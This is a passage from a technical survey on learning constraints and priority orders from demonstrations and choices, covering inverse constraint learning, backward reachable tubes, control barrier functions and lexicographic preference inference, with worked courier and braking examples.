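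The three-level problem cannot do worse than the two-level one, because $\lambda=1$ is among its choices, and it cannot do better, because every product $\lambda c$ is already among the costs allowed in the two-level problem. The problem therefore reduces to ordinary IRL, except that the learner starts from a known reward and looks for a correction to it.

The scaling condition matters in practice because Anwar and colleagues' network produces costs between 0 and 1. Without a multiplier, a cost of at most one minute would lower the short route to no less than −5, still ahead of the middle route at −6, and more training would not help.

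Hugessen and colleagues also prove, under stronger assumptions, that any solution of a standard IRL problem solves the constrained one. The set of policies must be compact, and the sets of possible rewards and costs must both consist of all weighted sums of the same fixed list of features. Those sums include negative costs, which act as bonuses. This result therefore doesn't cover the practical algorithm, which keeps costs positive so that the learned term can only discourage the agent.

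The reduction replaces a constraint with a penalty of the right size. This works for a ban in a finite problem, but the penalty may not single out the mixture of routes that a budget requires. The implementation partly avoids this problem by rewarding the agent for randomness.

### Simpler training on five robots

Hugessen and colleagues first tried a basic version that clips costs to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards. They then made three changes:

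- They replaced the clipping with a softer limit and added the average squared cost of the expert's own steps to the loss. This keeps costs near zero where the expert went and lets them grow elsewhere.
- They used separate critics, the networks that estimate future totals, for the reward and the cost. The reward stays fixed during training while the cost keeps changing.
- They periodically reset the last layer of the cost critic, because networks trained on early targets can become slow to adapt to new ones.

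They ran the method on the five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark, with five runs of five million steps each, and compared it with the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method. They used four summary statistics, including the mean and the median. The basic and full versions each had significantly fewer violations on three of the four, and the full version also earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from the first change. Separate critics and resets did not help individually and helped only slightly together.

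On one robot, both methods also kept their violation rates near zero when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. The simpler method earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

Part of the advantage may come from the underlying learning algorithm, because the two methods used different ones. Hugessen and colleagues tried to run the older approach with their own algorithm, but none of six settings worked consistently across the robots, so they do not conclude that IRL is always better. The tests also took place in the environments where the methods had learned, so they measure imitation rather than transfer.

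A blog post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applies the method to Duckietown, a miniature town for self-driving robots. The known reward was speed, and the constraint to learn was staying in the right-hand lane. On a large loop, the learned constraint nearly doubled the time in the correct lane compared with rewarding speed alone. Ordinary IRL and a hand-designed reward both produced robots that kept to their lane but hardly moved. The large loop was one of the training maps, so this was not a test on a new road. A real robot later made a few successful turns round a physical copy of the small loop, but it was running the finished policy and did not use the learned constraint to plan anything new.

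### A more valuable goal

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways to explain the same expert. Reward correction finds a term $\Delta r$ that makes the expert optimal for $r+\Delta r$. Constraint inference finds a cost that makes the expert optimal among policies that respect the constraint. They argue that reward correction, the simpler method, needs less data but can make the agent unsafe once the environment changes.

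The constraint inference method sorts the expert's unused actions by whether each would have earned more reward than the expert did. Actions that would have earned more must have a higher expected cost than the expert's behaviour, on the reasoning that the expert would have taken them if they were allowed. The other unused actions must not have a higher expected cost than the expert's behaviour. Sorting the actions requires an estimate of the reward each would have earned.

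That estimate requires data, and the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for reward correction and as $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ for constraint inference, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is about 11 at $\gamma=0.7$ and 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. Because both growth rates are upper bounds, they show that reward correction has the better guarantee, but not that constraint inference always needs this much more data. Reward correction also converged in fewer rounds in experiments on four grids.

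The difference in safety appears in a grid two cells wide and five long. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal, worth 10, is at the other end of the same side. The middle cell on the direct path is forbidden, and the discount factor is 0.7. A correction of −3 for entering that cell is enough to reproduce the expert's behavior. At the cell before it, going straight on is worth $-3+0.7\times7=1.9$, which is less than the 2.401 from going around.

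In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves near the start and the goal become random. The path through the forbidden cell is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.046, so the agent enters the cell. The higher reward alone would have caused this. Without the randomness, the detour would be worth 4.802, and the forbidden path would be better for any goal worth more than about 12. An absolute ban would keep the agent out of the cell however much the goal was worth.

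Yue and colleagues prove a corresponding guarantee for hard constraints. Suppose an action is forbidden and would earn more reward than the expert's behaviour in both the old environment and the new one. A correctly inferred constraint then prevents that action in the new environment. The guarantee covers only actions that would have earned more than the expert's behaviour during the demonstrations. It therefore would not cover a ban on the toll bridge, which is on the courier's slow, long route, and a van could cross the bridge if a delivery there carried a large bonus.

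The experiments used four 7-by-7 grids. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 or 15 afterwards, while the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. With the reward corrections, the agent violated constraints in the new grids. The inferred constraints kept it safe and let it earn about as much reward as an expert.

### New dynamics and near-optimal behaviour

Constraint inference keeps some of its advantage when the constraint is a budget on expected cost instead of a ban. Yue and colleagues set a budget of 0.015 on the first grid and varied only the new goal's reward. The correction was safe up to a reward of 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the inferred cost remained safe up to 2, the highest reward they tried.

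An inferred cost can also fail when the environment's dynamics change. Suppose a path has a true cost of 1, an inferred cost of 0.85, and the budget is 0.8. Both costs exceed the budget, so the path is correctly ruled out despite the error. Now suppose the dynamics change so that the agent slips off the path before reaching the costly cell 10% of the time. The expected cost computed from the inferred value falls to 0.765, so the learned constraint allows the path even though its true expected cost, 0.9, is still over budget.

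Safety alone is easy to achieve by closing every road that the expert did not use. Yue and colleagues therefore also ask how far from optimal an agent with the learned cost can be. Their proof gives the limit

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\eta}\left(d\,\sin\theta + \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $d$ is the error in the learned cost, leaving out differences that cannot affect behaviour, and $\theta$ is an angle that measures how much the dynamics have changed, which is zero if they have not. The term $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss that the new reward alone would cause, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. The true constraint must be the same in both environments, the agent must receive a bonus for randomness, and every policy must visit each permitted state with at least some minimum frequency.

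The limit can be very loose. The formula for $\sigma$ has the number of states and a power of the number of actions in its denominator. For a grid with 49 cells, eight moves and a discount factor of 0.7, like those in the experiments, these two terms contribute a factor of about 3.2 million. Unless $\varepsilon_1$ is extremely small, the guarantee is then of little use for predicting how the agent will perform.

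### One learned number, two uses

These results seem to contradict Hugessen and colleagues, who had written that their method loses nothing in transfer, but they propose using the learned function differently. In the new task, they would treat it as a cost in a constrained problem and fit a new multiplier, whereas Yue and colleagues define reward correction as adding the old term to the new reward without rescaling it.

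In the small grid, both procedures start from the number 3 but use it differently. If it is a fixed penalty of −3, it no longer keeps the agent out of the cell once the goal is worth 20. If it is the cost of entering the cell and the budget is zero, the multiplier rises until the agent goes round, however valuable the goal is. The example therefore shows that a fixed penalty transfers badly, but it does not rule out learning a reusable constraint with ordinary IRL.

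Researchers still disagree about whether the learned function is, as Hugessen and colleagues put it, a constraint "up to a scalar multiplicative constant". Their theorem shows that the two problems have the same best value, but many different costs can reach it. A correction without sign limits could explain the courier's behavior by giving the middle route a bonus of 3, and no multiplier would turn that bonus into a ban on the school zone. Keeping costs positive avoids this, but small errors can still matter. A cost of 0.01 on the long route has little effect as a penalty, but with a budget of zero it rules the route out. Anwar and colleagues' constraint network has the same weakness, so both methods require someone to choose a cut-off.

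In the continuous experiment, Yue and colleagues used a simulated two-legged robot that must not run back past a certain point. For the new environment, they increased the rewards by 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The inferred constraint transferred better than the reward correction, which led to violations. But this does not settle the question, because they tested reward correction, the simpler method, without the changes that had improved it, and ran each method only three times.

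Zhang and colleagues tested their learned maze constraints separately from the agent that had helped to learn them. They converted the constraints into maps of open and closed cells and gave these to a standard shortest-path planner. With these maps, the robot spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% with maps from ICSDICE. Even with a perfect map it spent up to 6% of its time there, because it could not turn instantly and its controller cut corners while following the planned path.

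### States where it is already too late

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, ten metres from a wall, has not yet crashed, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. In control theory, the failure set contains the states in which the failure has happened, and the backward reachable tube contains those states plus all the states from which the failure can no longer be avoided.

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that constraint learning recovers the larger set, the tube. A safe expert never enters the tube, because every path from there ends in failure. An expert who avoids only the wall therefore has the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube, and we cannot tell them apart from safe demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry apply the same idea to a finite map when they delete dead ends.

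The second step of the proof describes an ideal learner. It compares how often an unconstrained agent and the expert visit each state $s$. If $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are these frequencies, the best classifier gives the state a cost of

$$\hat c(s) = \ln\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

The unconstrained agent has a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert never enters the tube, so the cost there is infinite. Outside the tube, the cost is finite if the expert visits every state from which it can remain safe, but one expert with one task will rarely do that. Demonstrations from many tasks cover more of the space, but any safe state that they all miss will also look forbidden.

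Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. The state included the car's position and heading. An agile version of the car could turn at up to 1.5 radians per second, while a less agile version could turn at only 0.7 and had less control over its speed. The learned region resembled the tube that a numerical solver had calculated for each version, and it was larger for the less agile one. They suggest that earlier experiments missed the effect because the robots in them could stop or turn almost instantly. The grid tests by Yue and colleagues could hardly detect it either, because an agent in those grids can usually turn away from a forbidden cell on its next move.

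### A car with different brakes

Suppose a van is driving straight towards a barrier and can slow down at a rate of $b$. It needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop from speed $v$. The tube contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves the van less room than that.

| Speed | Stopping distance on a dry road ($b=8$ m/s²) | Stopping distance on a wet road ($b=4$ m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
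| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

If the demonstrations come from a wet road, the learned region forbids driving at 20 m/s with less than 50 metres to go. A van that avoids this region on a dry road has to start braking at 50 metres, although 25 would be enough. The van is safe but unnecessarily slow, and on a crowded map the constraint might rule out a road that it could use.

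The opposite change is dangerous if the van checks only whether its present state is forbidden. A forbidden region learned on a dry road allows the van to approach at 20 m/s until it is 25 metres from the barrier. If the road is wet and the van brakes fully from there, it still hits the barrier at $\sqrt{20^2-2\times4\times25}$, or about 14 m/s.

A planner that knows the new braking rate and looks far enough ahead avoids the crash. To stay out of the dry-road region until it stops, the van must begin braking at 50 metres, which is exactly the right distance for a wet road. The constraint therefore doesn't make the planner too cautious in this example, although Qadri and colleagues say that moving a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one does. In general, if the worse van can do nothing that the better one cannot, then it cannot avoid a crash from any state where the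 better van cannot, so it loses nothing by staying out of those states.

To recover the barrier itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. With the two braking rates, this returns the dry-road region, which the better van already reveals by itself. Combining constraints would help more if one vehicle braked well and another turned well. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics. If the constraint could depend only on position, slow approaches to the barrier would show that every position in front of it is permitted.

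*ILCL* (2025) learns rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how events unfold over time. In one test, it learned in simulation that a peg must keep stable contact with a surface, and a real robot then followed the rule in new settings. The demonstration was qualitative, so it does not show how often such rules transfer.

### From a learned region to a safety filter

To prevent accidents with the same vehicle, an engineer needs the larger set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that safety requires a forward invariant set, which the system never leaves once it starts inside. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can calculate the largest suitable set by working backwards from the failures, but someone must specify those failures first. The states outside a correctly learned tube form the same set, and nobody has to specify the failures.

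A control barrier function turns such a set into a rule for each moment. It gives every state $x$ a number $B(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. A control $u$ is acceptable if

$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha\big(B(x)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. For a robot that can set its speed directly, $B$ could be the distance to a wall in metres. With $\alpha(B)=B$ per second, the robot may approach at no more than 10 m/s from ten metres away and 2 m/s from two metres away. A safety filter takes the control that an ordinary controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest acceptable one.

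Yang and Sibai (2025) train these functions from demonstrations in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. Their method needs the system's dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the task but ignores safety. It simulates the reference controller with a filter based on the current constraint, then trains a network to distinguish the simulated states from the expert's. After several rounds of this, the network labels new simulated states as safe or unsafe. A second network learns $B$ from these labels and the inequality above.

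They compared the result with a barrier function trained on correct labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated area as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal.

| Task (collisions / successes) | Learned constraint | Correct labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with direct speed control | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 | 0 / 9.8 |
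| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadcopter | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0 |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the correct ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadcopter. Part of the quadcopter's gap came from a shortcut that tries a coarse grid of controls during training instead of retraining the barrier function in every round. Without this shortcut, the quadcopter's collision rate fell to 9.3% and training took about 25% longer.

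The inequality guarantees safety only if $B$ satisfies it throughout the safe set, and training a network on samples does not ensure this. The results depended strongly on the cut-off for calling a state unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set at 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the task. All the demonstrations came from automatic controllers with their own barrier functions, and the dynamics stayed the same between learning and testing. If the dynamics changed, for example from a dry road to a wet one, the filter would have to be recalculated.

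*Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) applies constraint inference to robots that share a space. If one robot uses a barrier-function filter, the filter's corrections reveal something about the constraint behind them. A second robot observing it can therefore estimate that constraint while the two interact, without collecting expert demonstrations beforehand.

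## Learning the order of known criteria from choices

A learner can infer a forbidden region from what a driver never does, but it can infer a priority order only from cases where criteria conflict. Researchers therefore usually learn such orders from choices between two options, each better than the other in some respect. The learner is given the criteria and has to find only their order. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, also learn the criteria themselves, which is harder.

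In each choice, a criterion can favour the chosen option, favour the rejected one, or tie. A lexicographic order explains the choice if the first criterion that doesn't tie favours the chosen option. Three criteria have six possible orders and ten have about 3.6 million, so trying them all soon becomes slow.

### Three choices between routes

Suppose the courier chooses between two routes on three occasions, and the observers know how the routes compare on safety, speed and comfort.

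| The chosen route was | Safety | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. safer but slower | for | against | tie |
| 2. equally safe, faster, less comfortable | tie | for | against |
| 3. safer but less comfortable | for | tie | against |

*On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) analyses a simple greedy algorithm for this problem. The algorithm picks a criterion that no choice contradicts, places it next in the order, deletes the choices it decides, and repeats. Here the first choice contradicts speed, and the other two contradict comfort. No choice contradicts safety, so safety goes first, and the algorithm deletes choices 1 and 3. The remaining choice contradicts comfort but not speed, so speed goes second and comfort last. No other order explains all three choices.

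If some order explains the choices, moving an uncontradicted criterion to the front gives another order that explains them. The criterion favors the chosen option wherever the two options differ on it, and the old order still applies wherever they tie. There is also always an uncontradicted criterion to pick, because the highest remaining criterion in any order that explains the choices is one. The algorithm therefore finds a consistent order whenever one exists and, unlike the greedy search for bans, never has to undo a step. Its running time grows with the number of choices and the square of the number of criteria.

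The greedy algorithm must delete the choices that earlier criteria have decided. Take-the-best, a rule proposed by psychologists, instead scores each criterion once, by the share of correct answers among all the choices it decides, and then sorts by score. Schmitt and Martignon give an example with four choices in which this fails. Call the three criteria safety, speed and comfort. Safety is right on every choice it decides, comfort on two out of three, and speed on two out of four. Take-the-best therefore ranks comfort above speed and gets one choice wrong. But both of speed's errors are on choices that safety has already decided. On the two choices that remain, speed is right both times and comfort only once, so the greedy algorithm correctly puts speed second.

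### Weights that fit the same choices

The courier's three choices also fit an ordinary weighted sum in which a route earns 3 points for being safer than the other, 2 for being faster and 1.5 for being more comfortable. The chosen route wins 3 to 2 in the first choice, 2 to 1.5 in the second and 3 to 1.5 in the third.

Two routes can differ on these criteria in 13 ways, if we count a comparison and its mirror image as one. The weights and the strict order agree on 12 of them. They disagree when one route is safer and the other is both faster and more comfortable. The safer route ranks first under the strict order, but the other scores higher under the weights, by 3.5 to 3. Observers can tell the two models apart only from that comparison, which may rarely arise in everyday driving.

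If the courier takes the safer route, the weights cannot be 3, 2 and 1.5, but they could still be the dispatcher's 4, 2 and 1, which produce the same choices as a strict order.

Schmitt and Martignon use doubling weights like these to work out how much data the learner needs. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of choices that a class of models can explain whatever the outcome of each choice. The higher the dimension, the more examples it takes to pick the right model from the class. For lexicographic orders on $n$ yes-or-no criteria, where the learner must also find out which answer to each criterion people prefer, the VC dimension is exactly $n$. A weighted sum with $n$ free weights has the same VC dimension, so assuming a strict order saves hardly any data in the worst case.

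An observer who can ask questions does better by setting several criteria against each other at once. With four criteria, the observer can first offer a choice between an option that is good on A and B and one that is good on C and D. The answer shows which pair contains the most important criterion, and the observer can identify it with a second question. With ten criteria, no method can guarantee finding the full order in fewer than 22 questions, because there are 3.6 million possible orders and each answer is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining ones.

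### One mistaken choice

Suppose the courier, in a hurry, once takes a faster but less safe route that is equally comfortable. This contradicts the first choice, so no order explains all four choices. Because putting either safety or speed first leaves one choice unexplained, the observers can't tell after this single lapse which of the two comes first.

When no order fits every choice, the natural goal is the order that contradicts the fewest. Schmitt and Martignon prove that deciding whether some order contradicts at most a given number of choices is NP-complete, which makes the problem as hard as finding the best combination of bans. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an order that keeps the number of contradicted choices within a fixed multiple of the minimum.

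The greedy algorithm still runs if it picks the criterion with the fewest contradictions at each step. With $n$ criteria, it makes at most $n$ times as many errors as the best order, and it can come within a factor of two of that limit. In one of Schmitt and Martignon's examples, with six criteria and six choices, it gets all six choices wrong, while the best order gets only two wrong. The best order starts with a criterion that decides two choices wrongly and the other four correctly. The greedy algorithm leaves that criterion until last because four others each decide only one choice wrongly, and by then those four have already produced four errors.

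For moderate numbers of criteria, an exact solution is still practical. In *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007) use the fact that the errors a criterion adds depend on which criteria come before it, but not on their order. Their algorithm finds the best order for every small set of criteria and uses those results to find the best orders for larger sets. With 16 product features, it considers 65,536 sets instead of about 21 trillion orders, though each additional feature doubles the number of sets.

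### Letting the consistent orders vote

When there are few choices, the problem is instead that too many orders fit them. After the courier's first choice, which was safer but slower, three orders remain: safety–speed–comfort, safety–comfort–speed and comfort–safety–speed. No choice yet rules out putting comfort first, so the greedy algorithm may do so and predict that the courier will give up safety for a smoother ride, while the other two orders predict the reverse.

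*Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* (Yaman, Walsh and colleagues, 2008) therefore uses voting. One method samples consistent orders and follows the majority. The other starts every criterion at the same rank and demotes those that favor a rejected option. On the courier's three choices, the second method first demotes speed, because speed and safety cancel out in choice 1. It demotes comfort after choice 2 and again on the second pass, when comfort and speed cancel out. The ranks settle at 1 for safety, 2 for speed and 3 for comfort.

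In simulations with 15 criteria and between 2 and 20 observed choices, both voting methods predicted new choices better on average than the greedy algorithm. After two choices, the greedy algorithm's worst orders predicted only about 30% of new choices correctly, which is worse than random guessing. The simulated choices all followed a strict order without errors, so the experiment didn't test how well voting predicts the choices of people who make mistakes or trade criteria off.

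Yaman and colleagues also found that rough prior knowledge helped a great deal when data were scarce. For example, if a designer knows which three of nine criteria belong at the top, which three in the middle and which three at the bottom, only 216 of the 362,880 complete orders remain possible.

### Orders that depend on context

Some people don't rank criteria in a single order. *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) describes a buyer who prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, colour comes next, because the buyer doesn't want to bring a dull black one to meetings. Among desktops, the type of disc drive matters more than colour, and black is better than yellow. A tree can represent these preferences, with the type of computer at the root and a separate order of criteria on each branch.

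If the data contain no errors, a version of the greedy algorithm can build such trees. It places an attribute that no choice contradicts at the root, splits the choices by its value, and continues separately on each branch. Booth and colleagues proved that this works for five of the six kinds of tree they studied. It fails for the sixth, where the order of attributes may differ between branches but each attribute's preferred value is unknown at the start and must be the same everywhere. For example, the algorithm may set yellow as the better value on the laptop branch when the desktop branch needs black. Finding a consistent tree of this kind is NP-complete. If the data contain errors, finding the best tree is NP-complete for all six kinds.

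Flexible trees also need far more data. If the preferred value of an attribute may depend on the values of more important attributes, the VC dimension rises from $n$ to $2^n-1$, or from 10 to 1,023 with ten attributes. Booth and colleagues point out that decision trees have a VC dimension of the same order and still work well in practice. But an observer who has seen a few dozen trips could hardly tell a courier whose priorities depend on the weather from one who sometimes makes mistakes.

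### Learning from chosen items alone

A demonstration shows which route the courier took but not which alternatives the courier considered. Similarly, shop records list what customers bought but not what they rejected. In *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018) look for the order that places the purchased items as high as possible on average. They assume that the higher people rank an item, the more likely they are to end up with it, even if advertising or poor availability sometimes leads them to another.

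With $n$ yes-or-no criteria, the rank of an item $o$ among all $2^n$ combinations is

$$\text{rank}(o) = 2^n - \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2^{\,n-i}\,\delta_i(o),$$

where $\delta_i(o)$ is 1 if the item has the preferred value on the $i$-th criterion and 0 otherwise. An item with every preferred value has rank 1. To minimise the average rank, the learner treats the more common value of each criterion as the preferred one and sorts the criteria by how common that value is. Suppose that out of 100 trips, 95 avoid the school zone, 80 are on time and 60 use smooth roads. The order safety, speed, comfort gives an average rank of 2.0 out of 8, and the reverse order gives 3.05.

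This problem stays tractable despite errors, unlike learning from pairs, because each criterion contributes separately to the average. In a follow-up, *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) prove that an efficient algorithm always finds the best unconditional order. They also show that the number of purchases needed for a given accuracy grows at most logarithmically with the number of attributes.

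The assumption about frequency is a serious weakness for driving. If 99% of the routes in a city are smooth, smooth roads will appear on nearly every trip and comfort will be ranked first, even for a courier who doesn't care about it. The maximum-entropy methods correct for this by comparing the trips with what a model of the map predicts. The assumption fits a car configurator better, because buyers can combine most options freely.

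The 2018 paper tests the method on sales records from the carmaker Renault, covering 27,088 cars with 48 attributes. The researchers replayed each sale, revealing the buyer's choices one at a time in random order and predicting each from those before it. The predictions were right 78.2% of the time with one tree and one attribute at each node, and 88.0% of the time with three trees, one for each of three groups of similar cars, and up to three attributes at a node. The trees make useful recommendations, but the test included no additive model for comparison, so it isn't evidence that car buyers think lexicographically.

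### Do people choose this way?

Yee and colleagues directly compared lexicographic rules with additive models. They asked 339 people about 32 smartphones that differed in seven features, such as brand, price and operating system. Some people ranked all the phones, while others picked the ones they would consider and ranked only those. The researchers fitted a lexicographic rule to each person's answers. They also fitted two standard additive methods twice each, once freely and once with weights close enough together that minor features could make up for a major one. Without that limit, an additive model can reproduce a strict lexicographic order, though with 16 feature levels its largest weight would have to be 32,768 times its smallest.

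For most respondents, the lexicographic rule predicted choices in a new task at least as well as the additive models. The same was true of 201 people who had rated computers in an earlier study. The rule did relatively better when people ranked every phone than when they first picked a few. But both results include ties, and the rule was more flexible than an order of criteria. It could put BlackBerry phones first, then phones with Microsoft software, then Nokias, switching between brand and operating system.

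Lexicographic choice appears much more common when this flexibility is allowed. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2007) found that two-thirds of the people in a study of personal computers used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard kind. For tablet computers, *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* (Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli, 2019) inferred rules for individuals that predicted choices substantially better than a multinomial logit, a common additive model. Those rules also outperformed the ones a greedy algorithm found, so lexicographic rules may have fit poorly in older studies partly because the search method missed better ones.

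Other results favour weighing and adding. *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* (Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich, 2009) tested the algorithm of Yee and colleagues in an online study in which people rated and ranked products. The additive model predicted new answers better overall, although the lexicographic model was better for a considerable minority of people. The lexicographic model did better on rankings than on ratings, perhaps because ranking makes people compare products directly. The paper also reviews earlier experiments in which people chose lexicographically under time pressure or when information cost money. When information was free and people had time to use it, additive models usually predicted their choices better.

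For many people, the data don't show whether they follow a strict order. Yee and colleagues describe a psychological experiment by Bröder (2000) with 40 participants and four features. In it, 28% of participants fitted a strict order, and the other 72% didn't fit either a strict order or equal weights clearly enough to classify. Shops seldom have enough data on one customer to do better. In work on television sets, Jedidi and Kohli therefore group people with similar choices and estimate one order for each group, which could hide differences within the group.

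A camera study by Gilbride and Allenby (2004), which Yee and colleagues also summarise, found a pattern closer to a hard constraint. It estimated that 58% of people first rejected cameras on a single feature and 33% on two, while 8% weighed all the features from the start. Someone who rules out cameras above a certain price and then trades off the remaining features has a ban and an ordinary reward, not a priority order. Neither a strict order nor a weighted sum would describe that person correctly, so a study that fits only those two models would get the wrong answer.

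All of these studies concern consumer products, and a person may apply strict priorities when choosing a product but make trade-offs when driving, or the reverse. For example, someone who ranks phones by brand may still weigh a small risk of a collision against ten minutes of driving.

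## Learning the criteria and their order together

Shoppers who compare phones by brand or operating system often find ties, so lower-ranked criteria regularly decide the choice. With continuous measures such as collision risk, exact ties are so rare that the first criterion in a strict order decides nearly every choice.

This also makes the lower criteria almost impossible to learn. If a tiny difference in safety settles each of the courier's choices, even a thousand choices won't show whether speed or comfort comes next. A learner that has to find both the criteria and their order therefore needs a rule for when a difference is too small to count. Researchers who design planning algorithms had already tried several such rules.

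### Enough food for Leibniz's ass

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) points out that a second criterion is useful only if the first has several optimal solutions. It illustrates this with Leibniz's ass, a hungry animal standing midway between two plates of food. If the ass eats from one plate, the food on the other may disappear, and if it guards both, it starves. The ass should eat enough to stay alive and, subject to that, lose as few plates of food as possible.

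To express this, they cap the first criterion at a value called a threshold. If $V_1$ is the expected amount of food and $c$ is the amount needed to survive, the first criterion becomes $\min(V_1, c)$. All policies that provide enough food now tie at $c$ and are ranked by the second criterion.

The cap causes a problem for planning algorithms, which calculate values step by step from the end of a task. Suppose the courier's employer wants an average of at least 10 deliveries a day. One district offers 20 deliveries on half of all days and 5 on the others, so its average of 12.5 is enough. But the step-by-step calculation caps each outcome at 10 before averaging, which gives 7.5, so the district seems to fall short. Any policy that passes this calculation meets the threshold, but the calculation also rejects some policies that meet it. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation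 may lose optimal solutions for this reason.

Gabor and colleagues tested the approach on noughts and crosses, where the first criterion was to avoid losing and the second was to finish quickly. After training against opponents of five strengths, the two-criterion learner avoided defeat in 85% to 100% of the endings it could reach, compared with 73% to 76% for a learner with only the first criterion. But the second criterion helped mainly by making untried moves look attractive. When the one-criterion learner was given a standard method of exploring, it did about as well as the two-criterion learner.

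### Allowing a small loss

Setting a threshold requires knowing what level is good enough. Slack is instead defined relative to the best available option. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) explains the difference with two instructions: "I need to get there in 30 minutes" sets a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" allows slack.

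Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced slack because they found a strict order too rigid to allow even a large saving in cost for a minimal risk. Their algorithm finds the best value attainable on the first criterion and keeps the actions that come close to it. Among these, it finds the best value on the second criterion, and so on. If the designer allows a total loss of $\delta$ on a criterion, each single action may lose at most

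$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total loss within $\delta$ even if the agent uses its full allowance at every step, because the discounted losses then add up to $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$. This guarantee makes the allowance for each action very small. With a discount factor of 0.99, a total slack of one minute allows each turn to add only 0.6 seconds. A turn that adds ten seconds is then unacceptable, even if the rest of the route adds no delay.

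Wray and colleagues applied the algorithm to a car that can drive itself on main roads. Travel time comes first when the driver is attentive, with ten seconds of slack, and avoiding fatigue comes first when the driver is tired. On a map of part of Boston, the policy took a direct route while the driver was attentive and a longer one with more automated driving when the driver was tired. A single set of weights cannot always reproduce such a policy, because the two conditions may require conflicting weights. Across ten city maps, planning with ordered criteria took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum. When the order changes between states, Wray and colleagues can prove that the algorithm converges only by assuming that the group of states with the largest error converges first and then stays fixed.

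### Tolerances and third criteria

Skalse and colleagues instead use a tolerance, $\tau$, to treat nearly equal value estimates as tied. Their agents learn the value of each action from experience, so two equally safe actions will rarely have exactly equal estimates. Their proof that the agent ends up with a strictly optimal policy requires $\tau$ to be smaller than every gap between the true values of two actions. They concede that designers generally cannot know this limit beforehand. Read literally, the condition also requires every gap to be above zero, which would rule out the exact ties that let lower criteria matter, so it presumably applies only to nonzero gaps.

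If the tolerance is larger, they can still prove that the agent eventually loses at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on each of the first two criteria. They prove no such limit for the third, and a simple example shows why it can fail. Suppose the courier compares two routes with a tolerance of 0.1:

| | Safety | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Route B | 9.95 | 8 | 0 |

A strict order selects A because it is safer. With the tolerance, the routes tie on safety, and B is chosen because it is faster. The courier gives up 0.05 on safety and all 10 points of comfort to gain 3 on speed. Making A more comfortable would not change the choice, so the possible loss of comfort has no upper limit.

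One of their experiments shows what can happen when an agent cannot make progress on its first criterion. A simulated car had to cross a busy junction, with avoiding collisions as its first priority and reaching its destination as its second. None of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions much better than an agent acting at random, but they still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms "fail gracefully" here, though a designer who put safety first might prefer a car that stopped.

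### A courier who never arrives

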